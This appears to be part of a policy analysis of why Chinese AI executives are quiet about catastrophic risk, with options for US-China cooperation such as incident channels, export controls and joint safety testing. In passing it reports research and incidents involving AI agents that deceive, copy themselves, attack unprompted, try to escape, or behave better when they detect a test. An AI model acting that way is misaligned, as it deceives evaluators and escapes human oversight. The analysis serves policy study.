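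The association's structure supports that judgment. It appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and unlike the British institute, it didn't test models. Its website was only in English, and its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name. Its members were universities, state-backed research centres and bodies under the industry ministry, so the study offers little evidence about what company heads believed. It does suggest that the association put hardly any pressure on them.

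Four months later, Carnegie analysts Sheehan and Singer (2025) concluded in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework was written mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers. TC260 had released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the United Nations General Assembly was meeting the following week. The committee had also turned version 1.0 into a draft list of technical standards within four months. This reading is compatible with the earlier Carnegie one, because the state can join foreign talks for diplomatic reasons and still want rules at home.

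Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 covered catastrophe in more depth than its predecessor. It discussed terrorists who might learn about weapons from AI, and it proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. But they thought China still gave more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

Alibaba and Huawei appear in the framework's acknowledgments, so some of their staff must have worked on a document that discusses loss of control. We don't know which parts they wrote or whether their chief executives read it. Their involvement is evidence against the view that companies are constrained from discussing the topic, at least in work that the regulator organises.

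Officials may also worry about AI for a reason that company heads don't fully share. Sheehan and Singer say the Party fears AI escaping human control "and therefore the party's". A system that obeyed nobody would threaten the Party's power long before it endangered humanity, while a founder would at first see it as a faulty product. Growing concern among officials is therefore weak evidence of growing concern at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

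### Reading the companies' promises

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) gives the most hopeful account of the companies themselves. Singer compared the domestic commitments that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024 with those that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul that May. Both groups promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal safety structures. Some of the wording was identical, and Singer inferred that the Seoul text had inspired the Chinese one.

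He also reported that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit. Only Zhipu signed there, so a lack of invitations can't explain why the others were missing. Singer didn't think they necessarily lacked interest. China often launches its own version of an international idea before joining the original, and a body under the industry ministry had organised the domestic pledge. The companies may have preferred a pledge that a ministry had already approved. Fear, a habit of compliance or ordinary prudence could each explain that preference, so the pledge doesn't favour any of the rival explanations.

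The Seoul text centred on limits that models must not cross, which was the most important point, while the Chinese text put more emphasis on data security and open-source models. Singer suggested that the Chinese government didn't want strict limits while it was trying to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. His explanation concerns the state's motives, so it doesn't show whether the companies would have accepted limits.

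Western companies haven't fully kept to that part of the Seoul text either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. So Chinese and American promises have become more alike partly because the American ones are vaguer than they first appeared.

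Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit. 01.AI and MiniMax did, but neither they nor Zhipu published the promised framework. Singer, Elmgren and Guest were more cautious in their October 2025 article for AI Frontiers, treating the developers' next steps as a key indicator of how seriously China takes safety.

### Concordia AI's view from Beijing

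Concordia AI publishes the fullest regular account of AI safety in China. Its founder, Brian Tse, advised OpenAI on the release of early language models in about 2019 and later worked with the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed research centre. He described Concordia as an independent social enterprise on The Cognitive Revolution podcast in October 2025. Concordia sits on national standards committees, advises government bodies and helps leading AI companies write safety frameworks.

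Few foreign analysts have as much access as Concordia's staff. They can learn what a standards committee is working on and why, and they probably hear how engineers and managers talk about safety when no journalist is present. But if they published those conversations, the companies would probably stop inviting them. Their reports therefore rely mostly on evidence that anyone can check, such as research papers, policy documents, international dialogues and published safety results.

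Concordia also takes part in the work it reports on. It co-wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks with the Shanghai AI Lab, and it helps draft standards. A reader who treats Chinese safety documents and Concordia's description of them as separate evidence may be counting some of the same work twice.

The organisation also has a case to make. Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng discussed their report in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast from Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute separate from the Carnegie Endowment. Ng said that influential people were claiming China didn't care about AI risks. The podcast's summary, in contrast, described the Chinese government and "AI community" as well aware of them. The term "AI community" is convenient for someone arguing that cooperation is possible, but it groups Andrew Yao with the head of a chatbot company.

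However, Concordia AI does publish findings that embarrass China. In May 2026 it announced that, across the Chinese and foreign models it monitors, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. Its tests also rank Chinese models below those of OpenAI and Anthropic on safety. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research group, reached a similar ranking by trying to break the models' safeguards, according to The Cognitive Revolution. We would expect the two rankings to differ if Concordia were shading its results to please China.

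The 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China*, by Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Ng and Tse, covers the year to June 2026. Concordia's accompanying database records 50 to 60 papers a month by Chinese researchers on frontier AI safety by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023. The papers deal with models that copy themselves, deceive people or behave better when they detect a test. The edition also found that half of the ten leading companies had published no safety evaluations.

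The two findings are compatible if universities and state laboratories write most of the papers, as Sheehan found in 2024. Scientists could have become far more interested in loss of control while company heads still thought about it as little as before. The number of papers also depends on funding and on how many Chinese researchers work on AI, so it isn't a direct measure of worry even among scientists.

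Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that people in Chinese companies and government talk much less than Westerners about when AGI will arrive. He said Chinese entrepreneurs care more about technological self-sufficiency, useful applications and profit, though some also hope that open models will help poorer countries. His account supports the application-first explanation, and it is more credible because he has an interest in showing that China takes safety seriously.

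His description is also a year old. It predates Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors and Z.ai's plan for a self-training system, so it now fits those two companies less well. People who seldom discuss dates for AGI in public may still expect it by a certain date.

### Kyle Chan on the founders

Kyle Chan makes the strongest claim about what Chinese founders believe. He argues that the leading American companies are trying to make AI improve itself, and that their heads think the point when this escapes human control might be close. Chinese companies are working on the same thing, he says, but they have less computing power and are making slower progress, so they believe that this point is "still technologically a long way off". He thinks Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and that this is why they concentrate on supply chains and adoption.

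Chan's explanation combines Chinese developers' doubt about timing with their distance from the frontier. He differs from Eric Xu, who said that these developers can't yet perceive the risks. In Chan's account, they understand the risks but expect them later.

Chan names no founder and cites no interview for this claim. He may have left out sources because a newspaper essay has little room for them, but readers can't check. His view of policymakers has some support. Concordia AI reports that CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, gave loss of control its medium-to-low ranking because it seemed unlikely in the near term. His view of founders is harder to reconcile with Liang's comment to investors that progress might become non-linear once AI speeds up its own research. But Liang didn't say when he expected that, so his comment doesn't refute Chan.

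The argument is also incomplete, because a chip shortage gives a Chinese founder reason to think that his own laboratory will reach the dangerous point late, but not that Anthropic will. If Amodei's fears about the internet are justified, a runaway American system would harm Chinese companies too. To stay calm, the founder must also believe that the Americans are further from that point than they claim, or that they will manage the danger when they reach it. Chan doesn't say which belief he has in mind, and different evidence would bear on each.

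His account predicts that if Chinese laboratories suddenly obtained many more advanced chips, their founders would expect the dangerous moment sooner and worry more, even before their models had done anything alarming. Founders who think the whole idea is fanciful wouldn't become more worried just because they had more chips.

Chan is more hopeful about officials. In 2026 they quickly issued a warning about OpenClaw, an AI agent that many Chinese people had installed on their computers. Later a senior official at the internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" and pointed to the incidents at American companies. Chan considers these signs limited, but they lead him to think the two governments might cooperate.

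### Whose views each reading concerns

Chan and Tse are both hopeful about officials but less hopeful about companies, a difference found in most of the literature. The table also includes fieldwork by Alvin Wang Graylin, who heard in Shanghai that laboratories regard safety as a matter of compliance.

| Analyst | Claim | Main evidence | Whose views | Bearing on executives' silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
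| Sheehan, August 2024 | Concern is mounting | Papers, speeches, Party documents | Scientists and officials | Makes a topic constraint unlikely |
| Wasil and Durgin, 2024 | Experts in both countries see extreme risks | Selected public statements | Scientists and officials | Very little |
| Singer, January 2025 | Companies' promises are converging | Text of two sets of pledges | Companies, with ministry backing | Fits several explanations |
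| Singer and colleagues, June 2025 | Experts are worried; the state mostly wants a voice abroad | Interviews and documents | Scientists and officials | Suggests little official pressure to act |
| Sheehan and Singer, October 2025 | Official thinking on catastrophe is becoming practical | Framework 2.0 | Officials and their advisers | Makes a topic constraint unlikely |
| Tse, in The Cognitive Revolution, October 2025 | Entrepreneurs want applications and profit | His work with companies | Executives | Supports an application-first culture |
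| Concordia AI, July 2026 | Research is growing fast, company disclosure less so | Papers and published tests | Scientists and companies | Somewhat favours low concern |
| Graylin and colleagues, August 2026 | Laboratories treat safety as compliance | Unattributed conversations | Companies | Supports an application-first culture |
| Chan, September 2026 | Founders think runaway progress is far off | None cited for the founders | Executives | Supports doubt and distance |

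The optimistic readings thus rest mostly on evidence about officials and scientists, and the sceptical ones on evidence about companies. Sheehan could be right that the Party has begun to take catastrophe seriously even if Graylin is right that few laboratories have. Readers who ask only whether "China" is worried may wrongly conclude that the experts disagree, because they will find both answers.

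Two analysts don't fit the pattern. Singer was optimistic about companies, but he relied on their promises. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was sceptical about the state, writing in May 2026 that China's willingness to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety was "low", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. McGuire and the Carnegie analysts differ in emphasis, but a government could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still be reluctant to bind itself to a treaty with a rival.

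Hopeful and sceptical analysts may disagree partly because they look at different kinds of evidence. Officials and scientists publish their views on risk, so anyone who studies them has documents to read. Analysts who study companies mostly notice what the companies haven't published, and secrecy can look like a lack of concern.

### Who explains the executives' silence

Of the analysts in the table, only Sheehan, Tse, Graylin and Chan discuss why company heads behave as they do, and none attributes his explanation to a named executive. Carnegie's work is mainly about the state. Sheehan's discussion of AI safety on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 was also about how Beijing was responding.

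In a one-sentence explanation in 2024, Sheehan wrote that technology executives often dominate debates on AI policy in the United States, but that Chinese business leaders lack "that eagerness or ability to shape public debates". Academics sit on the government's advisory bodies instead. An executive who lacks the ability is under some form of constraint, even if nobody has threatened him, while one who lacks the eagerness may just think that public warnings are a job for academics.

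The host of The Cognitive Revolution came to a similar view after two weeks in China in July 2026. Chinese signatories never published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. His best guess was that both companies and officials regard setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. He reported that companies there deal with the internet regulator every week and sometimes every day. He kept his sources anonymous, and Anthropic sponsors the podcast.

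If he is right, an executive could be worried about catastrophe, unafraid to speak, and still say nothing in public. He would instead raise the matter with the regulator and send engineers to help write the national framework, as Alibaba and Huawei did. This division of labour explains fairly well why companies haven't published their own frameworks, though Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish one and so can't have thought it improper at the time. It explains the silence about catastrophe less well, because Chen Deli evidently didn't think the future of work was a subject for professors alone, and several company heads have complained in public about chips.

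Chinese safety specialists may not talk about catastrophe the way Americans do either. The host asked a professor who has published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues at lunch compare their estimates of the probability of doom, and whether they read *AI 2027*. The professor said no to both and called the scenario "too political". He may have been cautious because much of *AI 2027* is about rivalry between China and the United States, but he seemed genuinely surprised that Americans trade such estimates. If people who study the danger seldom discuss its probability, executives probably hear little about it from them.

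One company head signed a warning about AI catastrophe, but analysts have paid little attention to his signature. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and issued a joint statement on limits that AI developers should not cross. Sheehan mentions that Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed it. Wasil and Durgin quote its warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", but they leave Zhang out of their list of major signatories.

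Zhang's signature may be the closest that the head of a leading Chinese developer has come to endorsing Amodei's fears. He was one signatory among many and probably didn't write the text, so signing it is weaker evidence of worry than a speech of his own. But he signed it in Beijing, beside foreign scientists, before TC260 had published its first framework. Two months later his company became the first Chinese one to join the Seoul commitments, and in 2026 it listed in Hong Kong. The state doesn't seem to have punished him or his company for his expression of concern about catastrophe. Z.ai's refusal to comment on the slowdown call in September 2026 is therefore more likely to reflect what Amodei proposed, or the fact that he was the one proposing it, than a rule against discussing catastrophe.

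## What each explanation implies for policy

If Z.ai's leaders objected to Amodei's proposals and not to discussing catastrophe, they might respond differently to another proposal. Its content should depend on why Chinese executives say so little, because evidence that would persuade a sceptical founder would not help one who is afraid to speak. Foreign governments can also deal directly with the Chinese state, which can give the executives orders.

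### If executives are afraid to speak

If political constraint explains the executives' silence, public appeals to Chinese companies will probably fail even when the founders privately agree, because a founder who publicly agreed with an American politician would seem to be siding with a rival power. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, has appealed to Chinese laboratories. Such an appeal can work only if the people who run the laboratories are already worried, feel free to reply and have the authority to change course. It gives doubters no new evidence and companies short of revenue no reason to spend money on safety. But it is easy to make, and some of the engineers may read it.

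Governments would have to agree first, so that a founder who talked about loss of control would be supporting his own president's policy. Xi has taken a step toward such an agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 19 November, in Shenzhen, he told Trump that their countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Chinese executives who want to work with Americans on safety can now cite that statement.

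Companies could then send engineers to closed technical meetings. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends unofficial "Track II" meetings for the less sensitive subjects and the official dialogue for the rest. Remarks at a closed meeting would stay out of the newspapers, but a Chinese delegation would probably include government officials or report to them. Organisers would therefore learn more by asking how a company checks that its model obeys a shutdown order than by asking whether its founder would welcome a slowdown.

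### If sales come first

Legal duties should work better than persuasion on a company that does little more than regulators and customers demand. One proposal is for Beijing to require AI companies to publish their safety policies. The rule would apply to every developer at once, so none would lose ground to competitors by complying, and no executive would have to say he was worried. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all missed the deadline they accepted under the voluntary Seoul commitments, but a regulator that can hold back a product would be harder for them to ignore.

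China already has most of what the rule would need, because it requires models to be registered and tested, which Sheehan says didn't dramatically slow innovation. Regulators would have to add catastrophic risks to the tests and publish the results. They may find publication harder to accept, because Chinese rules on vulnerabilities and incidents send information to the authorities, not the public. Companies could also satisfy the rule with vague statements unless it specified which tests to report.

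Abiri (2026) argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That agenda would suit the application-first explanation well, because the two governments could discuss developers' duties without knowing what anyone in the industry believes.

Foreign customers could require independent testing without waiting for Beijing to act. Graylin and colleagues found that foreign demand had become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories. If large foreign buyers, or the cloud services that resell Chinese models, asked for independent test results, the laboratories would have a commercial reason to produce them. The buyers would have to ask the same of American models, or Chinese officials could fairly call the requirement protectionist. The requirement also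 wouldn't cover people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

Graylin would also use relief from American sanctions as an incentive. The request he heard most often in Shanghai was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, and Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their own designations. He proposes a pilot in which Washington would remove a few non-sensitive companies on conditions it could check, and could relist them. Sceptics reply that this would give Chinese companies real capability in exchange for goodwill.

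Sheehan opposes a related kind of bargaining. He thinks the United States should refuse if Chinese officials offer more safety work only in return for looser chip controls, because advanced AI keeps producing new problems and a government making a half-hearted concession won't solve them. He is probably right about research into dangers that nobody yet understands, which a company can't do well just to satisfy a foreign government. But an incentive could still get a company to run a known test and publish the result. The two proposals therefore conflict less than they seem to, provided Washington offers incentives only for things it can check.

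### If executives doubt the danger

Better evidence matters most if executives think the danger is remote or the warnings are marketing, and who produces the evidence matters nearly as much as what it shows. A Chinese founder who distrusts Anthropic will discount its incident reports, but would find it harder to dismiss a result that his own engineers got from their own model.

Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", could help produce such results. Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for the sake of its national security, whatever the other did. They would also share what they knew about emerging threats and how to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering a new pathogen or deliberately evading a human operator. A Chinese laboratory that learned a testing method this way could apply it without having to trust the Americans' reported findings.

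Some tests also show people how to build the ability being tested. Sheehan would share techniques that improve safety much more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If technical exchanges seemed too risky, the two sides could discuss broader approaches to testing instead, but that is much less likely to change a doubter's mind than seeing a model fail a test.

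Graylin advises starting with a danger that Chinese officials find easier to accept. He thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make progress, but joint work against bad actors who use AI for hacking or for biological and chemical weapons might. This assumes that both regulators and laboratories have little interest in rogue AI, which is what his contacts told him in July. But he also found little attention to the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons. The subject may appeal mainly because terrorists are a familiar enemy, whom both governments can oppose without accepting any theory about how AI might behave.

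The advice already looks a little dated as it applies to officials. Since his visit, TC260 has issued version 3.0 of its framework, and Xi has raised human control with Trump in person. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, suggested opening the November talks with the question of which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. Graylin may still be right about the laboratories. A deal limited to bad actors would also not cover the case that alarmed Amodei, in which nobody told the agents to attack. Tests of hacking ability are useful against both misuse and loss of control, so even a government that cares mainly about loss of control could sensibly start with them.

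### If Chinese models are too far behind

On Eric Xu's account, Chinese executives should become more worried as their models improve, so foreign governments need to know whether they will worry early enough for it to be useful. American companies had their first serious warning in July 2026, and in September Amodei thought that a much more dangerous swarm could be six to twelve months away. If he is right, the Americans have 8 to 14 months between the warning and the danger. Chinese companies would have the same amount of time to prepare if they stayed a constant few months behind. They would have less if they were catching up, and more if they used the American reports to start preparing before their own first warning.

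Those months may be enough to hire testers and write a policy for holding back a release, but they are probably too few for two rival governments to negotiate a slowdown and check compliance if talks begin only after the first Chinese incident. If a government believes Xu, it should therefore ask Chinese companies for conditional promises now, such as keeping a model's weights private if the model can attack a network unaided. An executive who really thinks his models are far from that point gives up very little by agreeing. If he refused, he would probably have some reason other than low concern for his silence.

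Amodei's plan pairs a slowdown with tighter export controls because a company can slow down only as long as its lead lasts. With a six-month lead, it can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind, so keeping chips from China allows more time for caution. The plan therefore assumes little voluntary restraint from Chinese companies in the near term, whether because they are unconcerned or because nobody could verify their restraint.

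If Xu is right, the controls would delay both dangerous Chinese models and Chinese concern about them. The controls might also leave laboratories with less computing power for safety tests, as Graylin's contacts argued. If Chinese executives are worried but constrained from saying so, pairing the controls with a slowdown makes it even harder for a Chinese founder to support the slowdown. The pairing does the least harm if executives doubt the danger, because they wouldn't have supported a slowdown anyway.

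Washington tried a similar combination in November. On the 16th, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad. Graylin had heard that Chinese laboratories do most of their frontier training on foreign chips reached through partners outside China, so the rules could hurt them. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The summit still went ahead, and both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough. Export controls evidently don't stop the two governments from talking, though they may limit what the governments can agree on.

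### The channel for AI incidents

China and the United States agreed in September to warn each other about serious AI incidents. After the Beijing summit in May, they decided to hold an official dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the first round in the United States in September. China's commerce ministry said the round was part of regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

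ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents" and another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents" and an exchange "in November 2026". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the White House's term doesn't limit the channel to superhuman systems.

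Describing the plans on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

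The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the China-US AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. In early December, it was still unconfirmed whether the round had taken place. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but a summit isn't a substitute for officials working out when to send an alert and what to put in it.

玉渊谭天, which said it had spoken to people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, had listed these gaps in early October. It wanted the governments to settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one fails to report. The July attack, for example, hit real targets but did little damage, so depending on the reporting threshold, Washington would have had to tell Beijing immediately or not at all.

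The channel would be useful if executives feel constrained, because they would report to their own government and never have to speak in public. It would be less useful if laboratories are unconcerned, because Beijing can pass on only what companies notice and report. A company that never tests whether its agents try to escape may not recognise an attempt when it happens.

Placing the dialogue within trade talks gives it senior officials and regular meetings, but it also puts AI safety next to tariffs and chips, where negotiators would naturally turn to the bargaining that Sheehan warns against. Neither Bessent nor He is an AI specialist. Graylin thinks the United States lacks both the officials to carry out a technical arrangement with China and the political coalition to sustain it. Trump's own position adds to the difficulty, since he was publicly rejecting guardrails while the first round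 took place, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

A second understanding, from Shenzhen, is vaguer still. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement covers armed forces, not commercial laboratories, but an incident channel with equally vague terms would be no more dependable.

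### What a misreading would cost

A government that acts on the wrong explanation can miss a deal that was available or rely on one that doesn't hold.

| What a government assumes | What is actually true | What it would probably do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives are unconcerned | They are worried and afraid to say so | Give up on the companies and rely on chip controls | It may forgo a deal that they would have kept |
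| Executives are worried and afraid | They are unconcerned | Rest a deal on their supposed private wish to slow down | It holds back its own companies while Chinese ones quietly carry on |
| They doubt the danger | Sales come first | Send more evidence | Engineers read the reports, but nobody pays for the tests |
| Sales come first | They doubt the danger | Rely on legal duties | Companies pass the required tests and look for nothing else |
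| They will worry once their models improve | They doubt the danger at any level of ability | Wait | Months pass and the concern never arrives |
| They doubt the danger at any level of ability | They would worry if their models were better | Stop trying to persuade them | It isn't talking to them when they become ready to listen |

The first two mistakes are the most serious. A government that wrongly gives up on a deal can try again later, if there is enough time, but one that slows its own companies in return for an empty promise may permanently lose its lead. It therefore seems safer to assume that executives are unconcerned, although treating a worried founder as an adversary may remove whatever chance he had of arguing for restraint at home.

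Inspections reduce how much a government needs to know about executives' beliefs. Suppose, with invented values, that a government gains 10 points from a mutual slowdown if Chinese companies comply and loses 20 if they cheat. If p is the chance that they comply, a deal without inspections is worth making only when 10p − 20(1 − p) > 0, which requires p to be more than two-thirds. Now suppose that inspections lower the gain to 8 points but expose cheating early enough to limit the loss to 4. The deal is then worth making when 8p − 4(1 − p) > 0, which requires p to be more than only one-third. A government that thought compliance and cheating were equally likely should reject the deal without inspections and accept it with them.

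The Chinese state could also change p, because it can punish a company that breaks a promise the state has made. Foreign governments would then depend less on what Liang Wenfeng or Tang Jie believes and more on whether Beijing intends to enforce the deal.

### Measures that work under every explanation

Common definitions of AI incidents would be useful whichever explanation is right. Graylin describes a proposal from a session on AGI cooperation in Shanghai. Its supporters argued that the two countries don't need the same laws if they can agree on how to exchange information. They would need a shared list of incident types, a standard report form, and thresholds for how urgently to respond. A frightened executive could file a report because the rules required it, and one who cared only about sales would know what the law required. People who doubt the risk would get a record of real cases.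 If Chinese models are still too far behind to be dangerous, the system would be ready before they catch up.

Graylin cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules and signals to stop their warships and aircraft from colliding or provoking one another. They remained enemies, and neither had to trust the other's intentions. An AI agreement would depend much more on each side choosing to report incidents, because a captain can see the other navy's ship, but neither government can see an AI agent misbehaving inside the other country's data centres or laboratories.

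The two governments may also disagree about what counts as an incident. Chinese regulators include control of political content in "safety", and American officials wouldn't want a shared list of incidents that included a model expressing a forbidden opinion. They could avoid this by limiting the list to physical effects and unauthorised actions, such as a model breaking into a computer or copying itself to another machine. Reports could also reveal weaknesses that the other side's hackers might use, so a first alert would have to leave out most of the technical detail.

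Verification is easiest for models that anyone can download. Britain's AISI has already tested Chinese open-weight models without their makers' help, so foreign governments can check many Chinese claims today. Chinese testers don't have the same access to closed American models, and a fair arrangement would probably have to give some access to them or to a neutral body. American companies would object that this exposed their secrets. Outside testers also can't see a model before its release or a swarm working inside a company, which is where the July attack began. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than afterwards.

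Several of the people Graylin met in Shanghai suggested, unprompted, an international standard for safety tests modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. AI models would be harder to track than uranium, because someone can copy a model in secret without leaving a gap in any inventory. But a common standard would still let each country accept the other's tests, or repeat them when in doubt. China and the United States would argue over who should run it. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The Trump administration opposes what it calls globalist regulation.

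Sceptics would say that Beijing gives up little with each of these openings, while Washington could lose a good deal. Graylin accepts that they may be right about Beijing's motives. He would judge an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and lets each side check something it cannot check now. Chinese participants also had doubts, chiefly about whether the United States would honour an agreement. Doubts on both sides are a reason to choose measures that each can check without trusting the other.

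Sheehan expects less from formal checks. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and thinks a serious conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. That is plausible for the officials in the room, but regulators may understand loss of control much better than the companies they regulate. American officials would learn more about Chinese practice if engineers from DeepSeek or Z.ai were there to explain what they test for. Sheehan also concedes that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that the two governments would then have to adapt quickly.
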